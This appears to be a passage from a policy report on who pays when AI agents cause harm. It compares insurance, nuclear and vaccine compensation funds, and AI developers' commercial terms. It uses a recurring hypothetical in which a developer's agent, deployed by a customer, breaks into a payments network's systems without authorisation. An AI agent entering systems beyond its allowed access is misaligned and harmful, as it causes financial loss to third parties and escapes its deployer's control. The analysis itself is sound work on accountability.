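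Insurance cannot replace liability. Weil and Arnold (2025) make this point in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, their comments on a report that had suggested insurance alone would make AI companies bear their costs. Under a negligence rule, D owes N nothing if N cannot prove that D was careless, so D's insurer pays nothing and has little reason to ask how safe D's agent is.

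### Why insurers hesitate

Insurance works best when losses are independent. Suppose 10,000 businesses each have a 1 per cent chance a year of losing $1 million. If the losses are independent, an insurer can expect about 100 claims a year and will rarely get more than 130, so a reserve of $130 million will usually be enough. But if all of the businesses use D's model and one flaw causes every loss, the insurer pays nothing in most years and $10 billion in one year out of a hundred. The average annual payout is the same, but the insurer needs far more capital to cover the worst year.

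Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon said that insurers could handle one $400 million loss, but not 1,000 or 10,000 related claims from one AI provider's error (The Decoder, *Major insurers seek to exclude AI-related risks from corporate policies*). Insuring several providers may not spread the risk much either. Experts on a Washington panel said that different companies' systems may have similar vulnerabilities (Keith 2026, *Panel*).

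Insurers also have few past claims to set prices from, and AI models change faster than claims arrive. A risk with a short record can still be insurable. Trout's review of earlier catastrophic risks found that insurers priced rare nuclear accidents fairly well because they knew what they were insuring against. They did badly on terrorism before the attacks of September 2001, and on business interruption before the COVID-19 lockdowns, because they had hardly considered those losses.

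Uncertainty makes cover expensive. Insurers told Trout they might cover catastrophic AI risks up to a few hundred million dollars, at about 6 to 10 per cent of the policy limit per year. On a $300 million policy, D would pay $18 million to $30 million a year to cover losses that average $6 million a year. For cover above about $500 million, Trout expects D might find no seller.

High premiums are also the basis of an objection to strict liability. Geistfeld (2026), in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, argues that strict liability can hurt the people it should protect if it raises their cost of insuring against injury by more than the extra safety is worth. The objection is stronger when the injured people are customers, who pay a developer's premiums through its prices, than when they are strangers like N.

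### AI exclusions and AI policies

In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced three exclusions for generative AI that insurers can choose to add to their policies. Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) reports that the broadest removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", a category that includes defamation. A narrower one, set out in the Insurance Services Office's *Exclusion* (2025), removes cover only for personal and advertising injury. A lawyer told Insurance Journal in July that more insurers were asking state regulators for permission to add the exclusions, but Insurance News expected the 2026 renewals to give the first real indication of how many would use them.

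Some insurers have written their own exclusions. WR Berkley's would apply to "any actual or alleged use" of AI, according to Futurism's *Insurance Companies Are Terrified to Cover AI*. On a literal reading, a restaurant could lose cover for a kitchen fire because it had used a chatbot to write its cleaning rota. AIG also asked for permission to exclude AI risks, but said it had no plans to do so yet.

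*End Silent AI*, from the law firm Fenwick, compares this to what happened with cyber risk. Older policies didn't mention hacking, so insurers had to pay for losses they had not priced. They then excluded those losses and sold separate cyber policies. The same change for AI could eventually give businesses clearer cover, but some may have none in the meantime.

The new exclusions matter less to N than to someone with a physical injury, because general liability policies mostly cover injury and property damage. N would look to other policies. Stewarts' *When AI Goes Rogue* (2026), also by a law firm, explains that the victim's own cyber policy typically covers unauthorised access, whether the intruder is a person or a program. That policy might pay for N's repairs and lost revenue, and the insurer could then try to recover the money from D. B's cyber policy would not automatically cover an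 attack on another company, and its policy for professional errors would generally require N to allege that B had done something wrong. Trout adds that existing policies almost certainly exclude failures of critical infrastructure, which could defeat a claim if N's whole network went down.

Several companies, including Armilla AI, Munich Re and AXA XL, now sell insurance for AI risks such as a model performing badly, giving false information or infringing copyright, according to Reuters. Munich Re's policy for model errors pays up to $50 million, according to Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle*. If B had such a policy and it covered the break-in, N could collect $90 million from B instead of $40 million, but would still be $210 million short.

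George Lewin-Smith, who runs the AI insurer Testudo, said that the largest developers were willing to pay for billions of dollars of cover but that "it just doesn't exist on planet Earth". His business gives him a reason to emphasise the shortage, but the $50 million limit suggests that he is right. Nick Studer of the broker Marsh Risk also sees too little capacity, though he said that this was changing. Some people in the industry want the federal government to cover losses beyond what insurers can pay.

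### When insurance makes an industry safer

Even if D could buy enough insurance, it might become less careful because someone else would pay for its accidents, a problem known as moral hazard. Trout's 2025 paper asks when insurers reduce harm in spite of this. He works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which would probably benefit from an insurance requirement, although it did not fund the research. His argument runs roughly as follows:

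1. Insurance can make an industry safer only if companies were taking too little care without it, and if insurers have better incentives than the companies do.
2. Frontier developers probably take too little care over catastrophes that would harm strangers. They are racing each other for customers, and their founders may be overconfident. Safety research is expensive and helps competitors too, and one company's disaster would damage the reputation of them all.
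3. Insurers can correct this by inspecting developers, refusing cover to unsafe ones and paying for shared research, but they make the effort only under certain conditions.
4. Frontier AI meets some of these conditions, and a well-designed law could supply others.
5. The law should therefore require the leading developers to insure against named catastrophes.

Trout does not think the main problem is that AI developers could be judgment-proof. He doubts that the heads of OpenAI or xAI would behave much differently if they had to keep $20 billion in cash. He thought otherwise in 2024 and says the conclusion surprised him.

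| Condition | Does frontier AI meet it? |
|---|---|
| There are few policyholders, so the insurer can study each one closely | Yes, if the law covers only the leading developers |
| Losses are large and rare enough to justify the effort | Yes for catastrophes, no for everyday errors |
| Harm appears soon after its cause, so that premiums can respond | Yes for sudden accidents such as a break-in |
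| The law and the technology are fairly stable | No |
| Liability is clear and strict | Not under present law |
| The insurer is a specialist with little competition | Not yet, but the law could encourage one |

The evidence for the second condition comes from studies of pollution that Trout cites. They found that insurance did little to reduce routine pollution, or even made it worse, but reduced catastrophic pollution such as oil spills and leaks from storage tanks. Trout's example of a specialist insurer is American Nuclear Insurers, which employs nuclear engineers, inspects power plants and bases its premiums partly on what it finds.

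His preferred law would require developers to have at least about $2 billion of cover from a highly rated insurer, and would not let them use captives. He expects insurers to refuse to sell this at first, so he wants the government to encourage developers to form a mutual, an insurer that its customers own, and to threaten to make the insurance industry provide the cover if developers do not form one. He thinks a law that made thousands of businesses buy $100 million policies full of exclusions would achieve little.

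Trout's 2024 paper on nuclear power recommends liability that is strict, limited and exclusive. The later paper adds some of the reasons:

- Strict: under a negligence rule, an insurer can save money by helping D hide evidence of carelessness. An insurer with a monopoly might even want industry standards to stay low, because courts compare D with its rivals. Under strict liability, preventing the accident is more often the cheapest way to avoid paying.
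- Limited: a cap lets insurers calculate the most that they could lose, which keeps premiums affordable.
- Exclusive: if N could sue D, B and the company that runs D's servers, an insurer that covered all three might have to hold $900 million against a single $300 million loss. If only D can be liable, the insurer needs $300 million and can use the rest to insure someone else.

The argument for exclusive liability is good when the harm is catastrophic, but exclusive liability, like any channelling rule, gives B less reason to restrict its agent.

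The legal scholars Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff are more sceptical of insurance because cyber insurers have struggled to judge how safe each company is. Trout replies that an insurer can make cover conditional on particular safeguards, as cyber insurers do when they require a second login step. It can also charge companies more if they operate on a larger scale, since scale is easy to measure even if their safety is not.

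The premium alone is unlikely to change developers' behaviour much. At a 0.1 per cent yearly risk, $2 billion of cover should cost about $2 million a year. Even a premium of 10 per cent of the limit would be $200 million, which is small for a company with tens of billions of dollars in revenue. If $20 billion in cash would not change how a chief executive behaves, a premium of this size will not either. Trout's proposal therefore depends on the insurer's power to inspect developers and refuse them cover, and on lawmakers' willingness to stop a developer that nobody will insure.

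A mutual insurer for AI companies would also depend on its members' willingness to discipline each other. Nuclear operators did this through the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which every member of their mutual insurer must join. The Institute once got a utility's top executives removed by telling the board and the regulator about warnings the executives had ignored. But most American utilities served their own regions and had little to gain from another utility's delay. A mutual of AI developers would have to let competitors judge whether one of them was fit to release its next model.

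A $2 billion policy would pay N in full if the law listed attacks on payments networks among the catastrophes. After the $50 billion accident, the policy and D's own $10 billion would together cover 24 per cent of the loss, leaving $38 billion unpaid.

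## Compensation funds that pay without proof of fault

Even if the defendant is well insured, the insurer owes the victim nothing until the victim wins the case or the defendant agrees to settle. A no-fault fund can pay sooner because nobody has to argue about whether the defendant was careless. The victim still has to show that something the fund covers caused the loss, and with AI that may be harder to prove than carelessness.

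A law that creates a fund has to settle six things:

1. who pays in, and whether they pay before or after an accident;
2. what kind of event or injury triggers payment;
3. who is eligible, for instance whether companies can claim as well as people;
4. how the fund sets awards;
5. whether victims can still sue;
6. who bears the shortfall if claims exceed the money.

*The AI Liability Puzzle and A Fund-Based Work-Around* (2019) draws on the schemes that protect bank depositors to compare collecting contributions before and after accidents. Money collected in advance is available when victims need it, but a fund may collect too much for accidents that never happen. Collecting afterwards avoids this, but contributors then have to pay during a crisis, when some can least afford it.

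### The Price-Anderson Act

American utilities largely refused to build nuclear plants until they could get affordable insurance, and according to Trout this was part of the reason for the Price-Anderson Act. The Act is closer to pooled insurance than to a pure no-fault fund, because it secures the money for liability claims. But *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (Tran, 2026) describes the operators' liability as strict, so victims do not have to prove carelessness.

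The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses the reactors, gives the current figures in NRC's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*. The money comes in layers:

1. Each reactor site carries $500 million of private insurance. The average premium for a site with one reactor was about $1.1 million in 2025.
2. If the damage exceeds $500 million, the owners of all 95 reactors in the pool share the excess, up to about $158 million per reactor, or $15 billion in total.
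3. If a court finds that claims may exceed both layers, the owners can owe another 5 per cent, about $7.9 million per reactor.
4. After that, Congress has to consider whether victims need more.

The first three layers total a little over $16 billion. Victims of a larger accident would depend on a future vote in Congress, and a federal court would have to approve a plan for who gets paid first.

Reactor owners pay into the second layer only after an accident. They then owe the same amount for each large reactor, according to the Congressional Research Service (2025). They pay in annual instalments, according to the American Nuclear Society, so the money for a very large accident could take years to arrive. The society adds that the maximum contribution rises with inflation every five years.

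Equal shares are simple, but they do little to punish carelessness. Suppose one reactor causes $5 billion of damage to the public. Its insurers pay $500 million, and the owners of the 95 reactors owe about $47 million per reactor. The owner at fault pays the same per reactor as the other owners, which is less than 1 per cent of the damage. It would also lose an expensive reactor, which gives it a strong reason to be careful. D lacks that reason, because its model would still work after the break-in. The first layer does more to punish carelessness, because the insurers make a considerable effort to price the risk of each site.

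The Act's main test was the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Insurers quickly advanced living expenses to families who had evacuated and reimbursed more than 600 individuals and families for lost wages. They later settled a class action for economic loss, but other litigation did not end until 2003. Claims and legal costs came to about $71 million, roughly half of the $140 million in the first layer, so no money was needed from the shared pool.

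### The Vaccine Injury Compensation Program

The Vaccine Injury Compensation Program, which began in 1988, is much closer to a true no-fault fund. Its money comes from a $0.75 tax on each vaccine dose for each disease the vaccine prevents, according to the Health Resources and Services Administration (HRSA, 2025), which helps run the programme. The tax on a dose of a combined measles, mumps and rubella vaccine is therefore $2.25.

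Vaccine injury claims go to the U.S. Court of Federal Claims, with the health department as the defendant. The Vaccine Injury Table lists injuries for each vaccine and the period in which each injury must appear. If a petitioner's injury matches the Table, the court presumes that the vaccine caused it unless the government proves another cause. Petitioners whose injury is unlisted or appeared outside the listed period can still win, but they have to prove that the vaccine caused it (Federal Register, 2026).

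Awards have no overall limit. They cover medical expenses, lost wages and reasonable lawyers' fees, plus up to $250,000 for pain and suffering. The death benefit is $250,000. The programme can pay a petitioner's lawyers even if the claim fails, and those lawyers may not charge the client anything else.

In return, victims give up much of their right to sue. They generally have to file with the programme before suing a manufacturer. They can then reject the award and go to an ordinary court, but the U.S. Supreme Court held in *Bruesewitz v. Wyeth* (2011) that they cannot claim that a vaccine's design was defective.

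HRSA's *Data & Statistics* (2026) covers the programme up to 1 August 2026:

| | Since 1988 |
|---|---|
| Petitions filed | 30,096 |
| Petitions decided | 26,670 |
| Compensated | 13,310 (50 per cent) |
| Dismissed | 13,360 (50 per cent) |
| Average time to a decision | 2 to 3 years |
| Paid to petitioners | $5.0 billion, or about $378,000 per award |
| Paid to lawyers | $650 million |

The share of petitions that succeed has risen. It was 74 per cent for decided petitions filed between 2006 and 2024, and about 85 per cent for those decided between June 2024 and November 2025, according to Pearlman (2025), in *Report from the Department of Justice*. The overall figure is lower partly because 4,342 petitions were dismissed in fiscal years 2011 and 2012. Most of these claimed that vaccines had caused autism, a claim that had failed in test cases.

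About 60 per cent of the programme's compensation comes from settlements in which the health department has not concluded that a vaccine caused the injury, so a high success rate does not mean that the programme usually identifies the cause correctly. The programme has also become more expensive to run relative to what victims get. In fiscal year 2025 lawyers received 31 per cent of the money paid out, compared with 11 per cent over the programme's whole history, and the average award was about $138,000.

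A second federal programme, which covers vaccines, drugs and devices used in emergencies such as the COVID-19 pandemic, does far worse for claimants. By 1 June 2026, according to HRSA's *Countermeasures Injury Compensation Program (CICP) Data* (2026), people had filed 14,760 claims. Officials had decided 8,004 of them, found 149 eligible and paid 90. Neither programme requires proof of fault, but the second has officials rather than a court decide claims, and it does not pay lawyers' fees. Some of the refused claims may have been weak, so the figures don't prove that officials were wrong. But removing the need to prove fault doesn't guarantee payment if claimants still struggle to prove the rest of their case.

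### How well AI harms fit these models

Both funds cover harms from a short list of sources. The pool has 95 reactors, and a vaccination usually leaves a record of who received which vaccine and when. AI harms range from stolen money to bad medical advice, and the victim may not know which model was involved, or even that one was.

*Catastrophic Liability* (2025) calls nuclear energy the most direct parallel to frontier AI among the industries it examines. Critics of the comparison say that nuclear weapons involve central control, physical constraints and distinct catastrophic events, none of which apply to AI. The paper says in response that its comparison is with civilian nuclear power, not weapons. This only partly answers the critics, because power stations are also few, fixed in place and licensed, whereas anyone can run an open-weight model. The paper acknowledges that the sources and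 likelihood of catastrophes are less clear for AI than for nuclear energy.

A table of injuries would also go out of date quickly. Before the vaccine programme can cover a new vaccine, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention has to recommend it, Congress has to tax it and the health secretary has to issue a regulation. If adding an AI harm took three such steps, a table written for chatbots might still omit computer break-ins by AI agents years after the first one.

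Even an up-to-date table needs good evidence about causes. Manufacturers distributed more than 5.6 billion doses of covered vaccines in the United States between 2006 and 2024, and the programme compensated 11,050 of the petitions filed in that period. That is about two per million doses, although HRSA puts it at one. Researchers can compare how often an illness occurs with and without a vaccine, but they know much less about how often chatbots contribute to a suicide.

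Suppose that 1,000 users of a chatbot die by suicide in a year and that the chatbot contributed to 100 of the deaths. A fund that presumed causation in every case and paid $250,000 per family would spend $250 million, but only $25 million would go to the families of those 100 users. Requiring each family to prove the chatbot's role would require much of the same litigation that the fund was supposed to replace. Presuming causation makes more sense for harms that leave distinctive evidence, such as an agent's unauthorised entry into a computer system.

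The difficulty of tracing a harm to a particular developer can also be an argument for a fund. If investigators can tell that an AI agent robbed N but not which company built the agent, N has nobody to sue. A fund that all developers pay into could still compensate N.

### Proposals for AI funds

At present, AI companies pay most of the compensation for AI harms. *What Comes After Harm?* (2025), a study of responses to AI incidents, found 53 cases in which companies provided compensation. The amounts vary widely. DoorDash paid $2.5 million to settle a class action over misleading tipping practices, while a Milan court ordered Google to pay an entrepreneur €3,800 for autocomplete suggestions that had damaged his reputation. A fund would have to improve on these arrangements to justify its administrative cost.

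The 2019 paper on AI funds proposes industry-financed guarantee schemes that would pay when nobody is legally liable because the failure was unforeseeable. It favours compulsory membership, because the riskiest companies would be the most eager to join a voluntary scheme. It also suggests a separate fund for each field, such as health care or finance, under the agency that already regulates it. This would make the variety of AI harms easier to handle, because health officials could assess medical claims without having to understand payments networks. But each fund would have fewer contributors and could run out of money sooner.

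The paper also describes a narrower fund that the legal scholar Pearl proposed for people hurt in crashes of self-driving cars. Buyers and sellers would pay a tax on each car, and the federal road safety agency would run the fund. Victims could sue instead, but not after accepting an award from the fund. Manufacturers that joined would have to share data and take part in efforts to improve their designs. The fund would pay in full for injuries and deaths, but not for property damage. This fund is easier to design than a general AI fund because a car crash has an obvious time, place and vehicle.

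*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) prefers a structure like Price-Anderson's, in which private companies bear the first layers of a catastrophic AI loss and the government covers the excess. In return, the government could require security measures, transparency or payments into programmes for managing disruption. It could also give insurers summary scores from its classified tests of frontier models to help them set prices. The paper notes that the nuclear scheme has brought the government a modest net revenue. That is encouraging, but the scheme's top layer has never had to pay out, so the revenue doesn't show whether the government charged enough for the risk.

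Trout criticises how the government used to charge nuclear operators for its guarantee. It multiplied each plant's maximum power output by a fixed number, so an operator could lower its fee only by building a smaller plant. He tries to avoid this in his proposal for risk-based fees on AI training runs. He would spend the fees on safety research, using a formula that gives more to projects with many backers. In its standard form, the formula adds the square roots of the contributions and squares the total. If four developers each gave a project $1 million, it would receive $16 million, including $12 million from the fees. A project given $4 million by a single developer would receive nothing from the fees. This favours research that helps the whole industry, which no single developer has enough reason to pay for.

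Tran reviews the objections to a no-fault fund but does not propose a specific one. She finds considerable academic support for no-fault compensation where technology is opaque and responsibility is spread out. The dispute is mainly about whether to use public money. Vaccination protects people other than the patient, so taxpayers have a reason to support it. Private companies develop most AI for profit, and a state-backed fund could let them keep the profits while the public covers the losses. Tran thinks the case for public money is better where the government takes part in the risky activity, such as by deploying the system itself. On that view, developers should pay for N's accident, but taxpayers might reasonably contribute if an agent working for a government department had attacked N.

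### Harm across borders

A national fund does not resolve how victims abroad would be compensated. Tran gives the example of a company in Southeast Asia that builds a medical chatbot on an American open-weight model. If the chatbot gives dangerous advice, a patient may be able to sue the local company, but it is unsettled whether the American developer owes anything. Countries also differ in how much compensation they allow, how well their courts work and whether local insurers could cover the risk.

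Nuclear treaties direct claims to the reactor's operator and to the courts of the country where the accident happened. The Paris Convention and its supplement require at least €700 million from private insurance, €500 million from the national government and €300 million from the member states together, or €1.5 billion in all. The Vienna Convention lets each country set its own limit. Until the late 1980s, an accident in a country that had joined one convention did not automatically create liability for damage in a country that had joined the other. A third treaty, which the United States has joined, currently provides up to about $57 million more for an accident there, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

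A high minimum could keep poorer countries out of an AI treaty, while a flexible one would give victims of the same failure very different sums. Countries with little AI industry might also refuse to pay for accidents caused by companies in the United States or China. Tran expects rivalry between those two countries to make agreement even harder.

The no-fault scheme that the World Health Organization and its partners set up for COVID-19 vaccines is a more hopeful precedent. People in conflict zones and countries with weak courts could claim from it without suing a foreign manufacturer. But governments and manufacturers had an urgent shared interest in distributing the vaccines, whereas AI developers can sell abroad without such a scheme.

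Even without a treaty, a payments network in Kenya could recover from D if an American fund let foreign victims claim on the same terms as Americans. Excluding foreign victims would also weaken deterrence, since D would owe the fund nothing for break-ins abroad.

### A fund that would pay N

Suppose the United States has five frontier developers, including D, and Congress creates a fund for break-ins by AI agents. It might work as follows:

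- Contributions: each developer pays in $50 million at the start, which gives the fund $250 million. After a large accident, the fund can collect up to another $400 million from each.
- Trigger: an AI agent enters a computer system without authorisation and causes a loss. The victim must show that an agent running on one of the five developers' models probably did it, but not whose model it was or that anyone was careless.
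- Eligibility: the owner of the system can claim, whether it is a person or a company. People who merely depend on the system cannot.
- Award: the fund pays all of the stolen money and repair costs, and half of the lost revenue. N would receive $90 million, $30 million and $90 million, or $210 million in total. The first $120 million would be due within 90 days, and the rest once an accountant had checked N's figures.
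- Lawsuits: N can still sue D for the other $90 million, but not for losses the fund has covered.

The fund has enough money to pay N immediately. Deciding who should refill it is harder. Under the earlier figures, D's agent has a 2 per cent chance each year of causing this accident, and a precaution that costs $2 million a year would halve that chance.

| Who refills the fund | D pays | Each of the other four pays | Yearly saving to D from the precaution |
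|---|---|---|---|
| All five share the cost equally | $42 million | $42 million | $0.42 million |
| D pays the first $100 million and all five share the rest | $122 million | $22 million | $1.22 million |
| D pays everything | $210 million | Nothing | $2.1 million |

These savings don't include N's remaining claim against D, which N might lose. Only the last arrangement makes the precaution worthwhile for D, and by a small margin. The fund should therefore pay N, then recover the whole award from D, whether or not D was careless. The other developers should pay only if D is insolvent or nobody can identify the developer responsible.

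That exception gives D a reason to hide its involvement. If investigators can't connect D to the break-in, it pays $42 million instead of $210 million. But each of its rivals saves $42 million if the connection is made, so they have a reason to share what they know about suspicious agents. They would also have a reason to blame one another, so the fund needs its own investigators, the power to demand logs, and the presumption described earlier against a developer that can't produce them.

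The flat $50 million contribution would be too much for a start-up. The fund could instead charge a percentage of each developer's revenue from agents, much as the vaccine tax rises with the number of doses. This would discourage use but not carelessness, since developers with the same revenue would pay the same whether their agents were safe or dangerous. It would therefore be even more important to recover the award from the responsible developer.

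This fund could also pay the $840 million in awards if agents robbed four networks like N in one night, because it could raise $2.25 billion. It would cover less than 5 per cent of a $50 billion catastrophe. The statute should specify in advance whether victims would then share the money in proportion to their losses or taxpayers would pay the rest.

### Evidence that the fund was working

Independent experts could check a fund's decisions by re-examining a random sample of paid and refused claims without knowing the original decisions. If they often disagreed with the fund in one direction, the trigger for payment would be too loose or too strict. This check would be more useful than the share of claims that succeed alone, because a fund can raise that share by paying bad claims.

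The fund should also publish how many known break-ins led to a claim, how long victims waited and how much of its spending reached them. N's fund would be doing well if most victims received their first payment within 90 days, since vaccine petitioners wait two to three years for a decision. If lawyers and administrators took 31 per cent of the money, as lawyers did in the vaccine programme in fiscal year 2025, Congress would have reason to simplify the claims process.

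Deterrence is harder to measure, because break-ins might fall if network owners improved their defences, or rise if businesses used more agents. Researchers could count break-ins per million hours of agent use and compare the trend with the trend in AI accidents the fund does not cover, such as wrong medical advice. They would also need to track the share of break-ins that investigators could not trace to any developer. If that share rose after the fund opened, developers might be getting better at hiding their agents' involvement.

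## What contracts between developers and customers can settle

Tort law and compensation funds determine what an injured third party can collect. A contract between a developer and a customer mainly determines which of them bears the cost afterwards, and the developer usually writes it.

### The standard terms of three developers

Dickinson Wright reported in November 2026 that one of the biggest AI companies was making business customers "solely responsible" for its AI's mistakes, but did not name the company. The wording matches Meta's Commercial Terms, which apply to businesses that advertise on its platforms or use WhatsApp Business. Under the version dated 30 October 2026, customers are "solely responsible for and assume any and all risks associated with such AI ...", according to National Law Review's *Meta's New Commercial Terms*.

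Other developers have similar terms. OpenAI's services agreement makes the customer "solely responsible for all use of the Outputs", and Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* make the customer responsible for all activity under its account. The table uses OpenAI's agreement of May 2025 and Anthropic's terms of June 2025. Meta's cap is from an earlier version of its terms, as quoted by ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' terms.

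| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warranty | None on performance: "as is" | The service will match its documentation, but is otherwise "as is" | "As is" |
| Responsibility for an agent's actions | Customer, for all activity under its account | Customer, for all activity under its account and all use of outputs | Customer, for AI features and the content they produce |
| Cap on the developer's liability | Fees paid in the previous 12 months | Fees paid in the previous 12 months, except for gross negligence or wilful misconduct | $100 or the previous 12 months' payments, whichever is greater |
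| Excluded losses | Lost profits, revenue and data, and other indirect losses | Lost profits and other indirect losses, with some exceptions | Lost profits, lost revenue and other indirect losses |
| Developer indemnifies customer for | Intellectual property claims | Intellectual property claims | National Law Review mentions no such promise |
| Customer indemnifies developer for | Claims related to its inputs or to breaking the usage rules | Claims related to its applications, its content or a breach of the agreement | Claims arising from its use of Meta's business agents |
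| Customer's audit rights | None in the main terms | A copy of the latest independent security audit, once a year | National Law Review mentions none |
| Changes | Terms change 30 days after notice or posting, or at once if the law changes | Separate service terms override the agreement | Continued business use counts as acceptance |

Anthropic's and OpenAI's liability caps also protect the customer, but they do not apply to indemnities. There is therefore no limit on what a customer could owe under its promise to cover claims against the developer.

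OpenAI's terms are the most favourable to customers in some respects. National Law Review's *Artificial Intelligence Broke the Software Contract* explains that software vendors used to promise that their products would perform largely as documented, but increasingly exclude AI features from that promise. OpenAI still makes the promise, but it would help B only if the documentation included a relevant statement, such as that the agent would stay within the systems B had chosen.

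### Applying the terms to N's accident

N has no contract with D, so the cap does not stop N from suing D for the full $300 million. Job applicants have made a similar claim against Workday, which sells software that employers use to screen candidates. Mondaq's *AI Vendor Liability After Mobley v. Workday* reports that Workday called itself a software vendor, but the court let discrimination claims proceed on the theory that Workday acted as the employers' agent. The article warns employers that their contracts may still shift much of the cost back to them.

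If N sues B instead and takes its $40 million, B can recover at most $2 million from D. It might get less:

- B needs a basis for its claim, and D sold the agent "as is".
- A court may treat the money B paid to N as an indirect loss, which the terms exclude.
- Anthropic's cap counts fees that the customer has already paid. If B pays monthly and the break-in happens after three months, the cap is only $500,000.
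- If the agent is a beta service, Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms* limit the claim to $1,000 at most. OpenAI accepts no liability for beta services.

B could recover more under OpenAI's terms if it proved that D was grossly negligent, which means much more careless than ordinary negligence requires.

The cap can also defeat the purpose of reimbursement under joint and several liability. In the reversed example, B is a large bank and D is a start-up with $50 million. If the bank paid N's whole loss, it could ordinarily seek D's share and might get the $50 million. If the court applied the contract's cap to that claim, the bank would get only $2 million.

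B's greatest danger is an indemnity in D's favour. If N wins $300 million from D and B has promised to cover such claims, D can demand the whole sum from B, which would pay its $40 million and go bankrupt. This could happen even if D was entirely at fault. OpenAI's indemnity also covers reasonable lawyers' fees, so a claim that D settled cheaply could still be expensive for B.

Whether the promise covers N's claim depends on the wording. Meta's version probably covers it, because the claim arises from the use of an agent. OpenAI's probably would if B had built the agent into its own billing application. Under Anthropic's terms, B would have a better argument that the promise doesn't cover the claim, because B broke no usage rule, although D could argue that the claim related to the instructions B gave the agent. Many American courts require clear wording before they make one company pay for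 another's carelessness.

An indemnity from a poor customer changes D's incentives only slightly. D's expected damages fall from $6 million a year to $5.2 million, so its $2 million precaution, which halves the risk, still saves D more than it costs. But if B is a bank that can cover the whole loss, D expects to pay nothing and has no financial reason to buy the precaution. The bank would then have a reason to pay D for it, because the precaution would reduce the bank's expected loss by $3 million a year. They can make that bargain only if the bank knows about the precaution and can check that D has taken it.

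### What contracts do well

Contracts work well for risks that both the developer and the customer understand, such as copyright. In 2023, business customers worried that AI outputs would infringe someone's copyright. Mondaq's *Anthropic Joins the Party, Offers Copyright Shield to Enterprise AI Customers* reports that Anthropic announced in December that it would cover such claims, following companies including Microsoft, Google and OpenAI, and that this protection had become standard within about a year. The arrangement required no legislation, and it divides the risk sensibly because Anthropic chooses the training data, while customers remain responsible for claims that arise from their own data or their changes to the output.

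A contract can also reflect how much control each company has. Mondaq's *Contracting For Agentic AI Solutions* distinguishes general tools that a business uses to build its own agents from finished agents that a supplier sells for a particular job. It recommends treating the supplier of a finished agent more like an outsourcing company, with performance standards, broader indemnities and audit rights. If D sold B a finished billing agent that B could hardly configure, D should bear more of the risk than if B had designed the agent.

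Mayer Brown's *Contracting Opportunities And Challenges For Emerging Agentic AI Companies* (2026) suggests a schedule that lists what an agent may do, which systems it may enter and when a person must approve its actions. The firm recommends such a schedule to suppliers to limit their responsibility, but it could also help customers. D and B could agree that the agent may read invoices and send emails but not log in to any outside system. They could then raise D's cap from $2 million to $20 million for anything the agent does outside that list. Network records could show that the agent had logged in to N, so B would not have to prove what D knew.

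Companies can also revise contracts quickly. In October 2026, Meta announced business terms that would let it use content from customers' websites to train its products. Publishers objected, and Engadget's *Meta tweaks its new terms of service after backlash against scraping* reports that Meta removed the word "train" about a week after the announcement. But only Meta could make the change, and the terms still made customers solely responsible for AI mistakes.

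### Where contracts fail

The argument that informed companies can divide risks between themselves holds only if they negotiate. LegalVision's *AI Service Agreements*, written for Australian businesses, warns that customers cannot negotiate most AI providers' standard terms. A bank that spends $100 million a year might get a higher liability cap, but B probably has to accept what D offers. A customer that rejects Meta's terms has to stop using its platforms for business, which National Law Review considers unrealistic for most organisations.

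Standard terms can also change after the customer has accepted them. On 8 October 2026, Anthropic announced a new usage policy that would take effect on 12 November. Marks & Clerk's *Be Nice To Claude* (2026) points out that a business with a chatbot built on Anthropic's models may be exposed to its users' behaviour. Breaking the policy can trigger the customer's indemnity, so a stricter policy can increase what the customer has to cover without the customer signing anything new.

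Customers also know less than developers about the risks they accept. OpenAI's yearly audit report covers its security controls, so B would learn little from it about whether an agent tends to break into other companies' systems. The report is confidential, so B could not voluntarily share it with N, though a court might order B to disclose it. B would benefit more from a right to see its own agent's logs, reports of similar incidents and the relevant test results.

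Separate audits would be expensive. If 200 customers each audited D once a year, and each audit took $50,000 of D's staff time, the audits would cost D $10 million a year. One independent audit for $1 million could serve all 200 customers, provided the auditor could test the agents as well as D's security.

Anthropic has more access to its customers' information than they have to Anthropic's. For models it designates as "Covered Models", it may keep and review customers' inputs and outputs for safety, even if it has promised a customer not to retain them. This reduces B's privacy, but the records could help show whether D's agent attacked N.

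Some terms are also too vague for a court to apply predictably. British law implies a duty of reasonable care and skill into service contracts, but Mondaq's *Spotlight On Agentic AI* says that suppliers often replace this duty with a promise to follow "good industry practice", and that agentic AI has few widely accepted standards. A judge would have to decide what good practice was, much as in a negligence case, so the contract would settle little in advance. It could instead require specific steps, such as testing the agent before release, recording incidents and starting with narrow permissions.

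### The case for relying more on contract than on tort

Dean Ball, a writer on AI policy, makes much of the case for contract in his 2025 Hyperdimensional essay *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)*. He observes that American software companies have mostly avoided tort liability, because tort law deals mainly with physical harm and lawyers have struggled to define reasonable care in software development. Developers have therefore been able to offer software "as is" and disclaim liability by contract. Ball credits software with much of America's growth over the past two decades and thinks tort liability could halt that progress. He adds that rocket launches, mobile phone towers and COVID-19 vaccines benefited from limits on liability.

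The argument has some force for losses that D's own customers suffer. Suppose 200 businesses each pay D $2 million a year, and one fault costs each of them $20 million. D might owe $4 billion without caps, but at most $400 million if each contract caps liability at one year's fees. D can plan for the smaller sum and charge less, while a customer that needs more protection can buy insurance or pay D for a higher cap. If courts ignored the caps, every customer would have to pay for protection that some of them did not want.

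The argument is much weaker for N, which did not choose the cap or receive a lower price in return for it. If neither company had to compensate N, omitting the precaution would save them $2 million a year and raise N's expected loss by $3 million. Better bargaining between the companies would not solve this, because N takes no part in it.

Ball asks what should happen if an AI system financially harms an uninvolved third party, and whether small businesses without technical expertise should bear all the risk. He would keep the protection for traditional software but is unsure how long it should last for AI. He expects courts to weaken it without new legislation, because no general law exempts software from tort. One of his examples is Snap's speed filter, which displayed how fast a user was moving. In 2021 a federal appeals court let the parents of young men killed in a crash pursue a claim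 over the filter's design.

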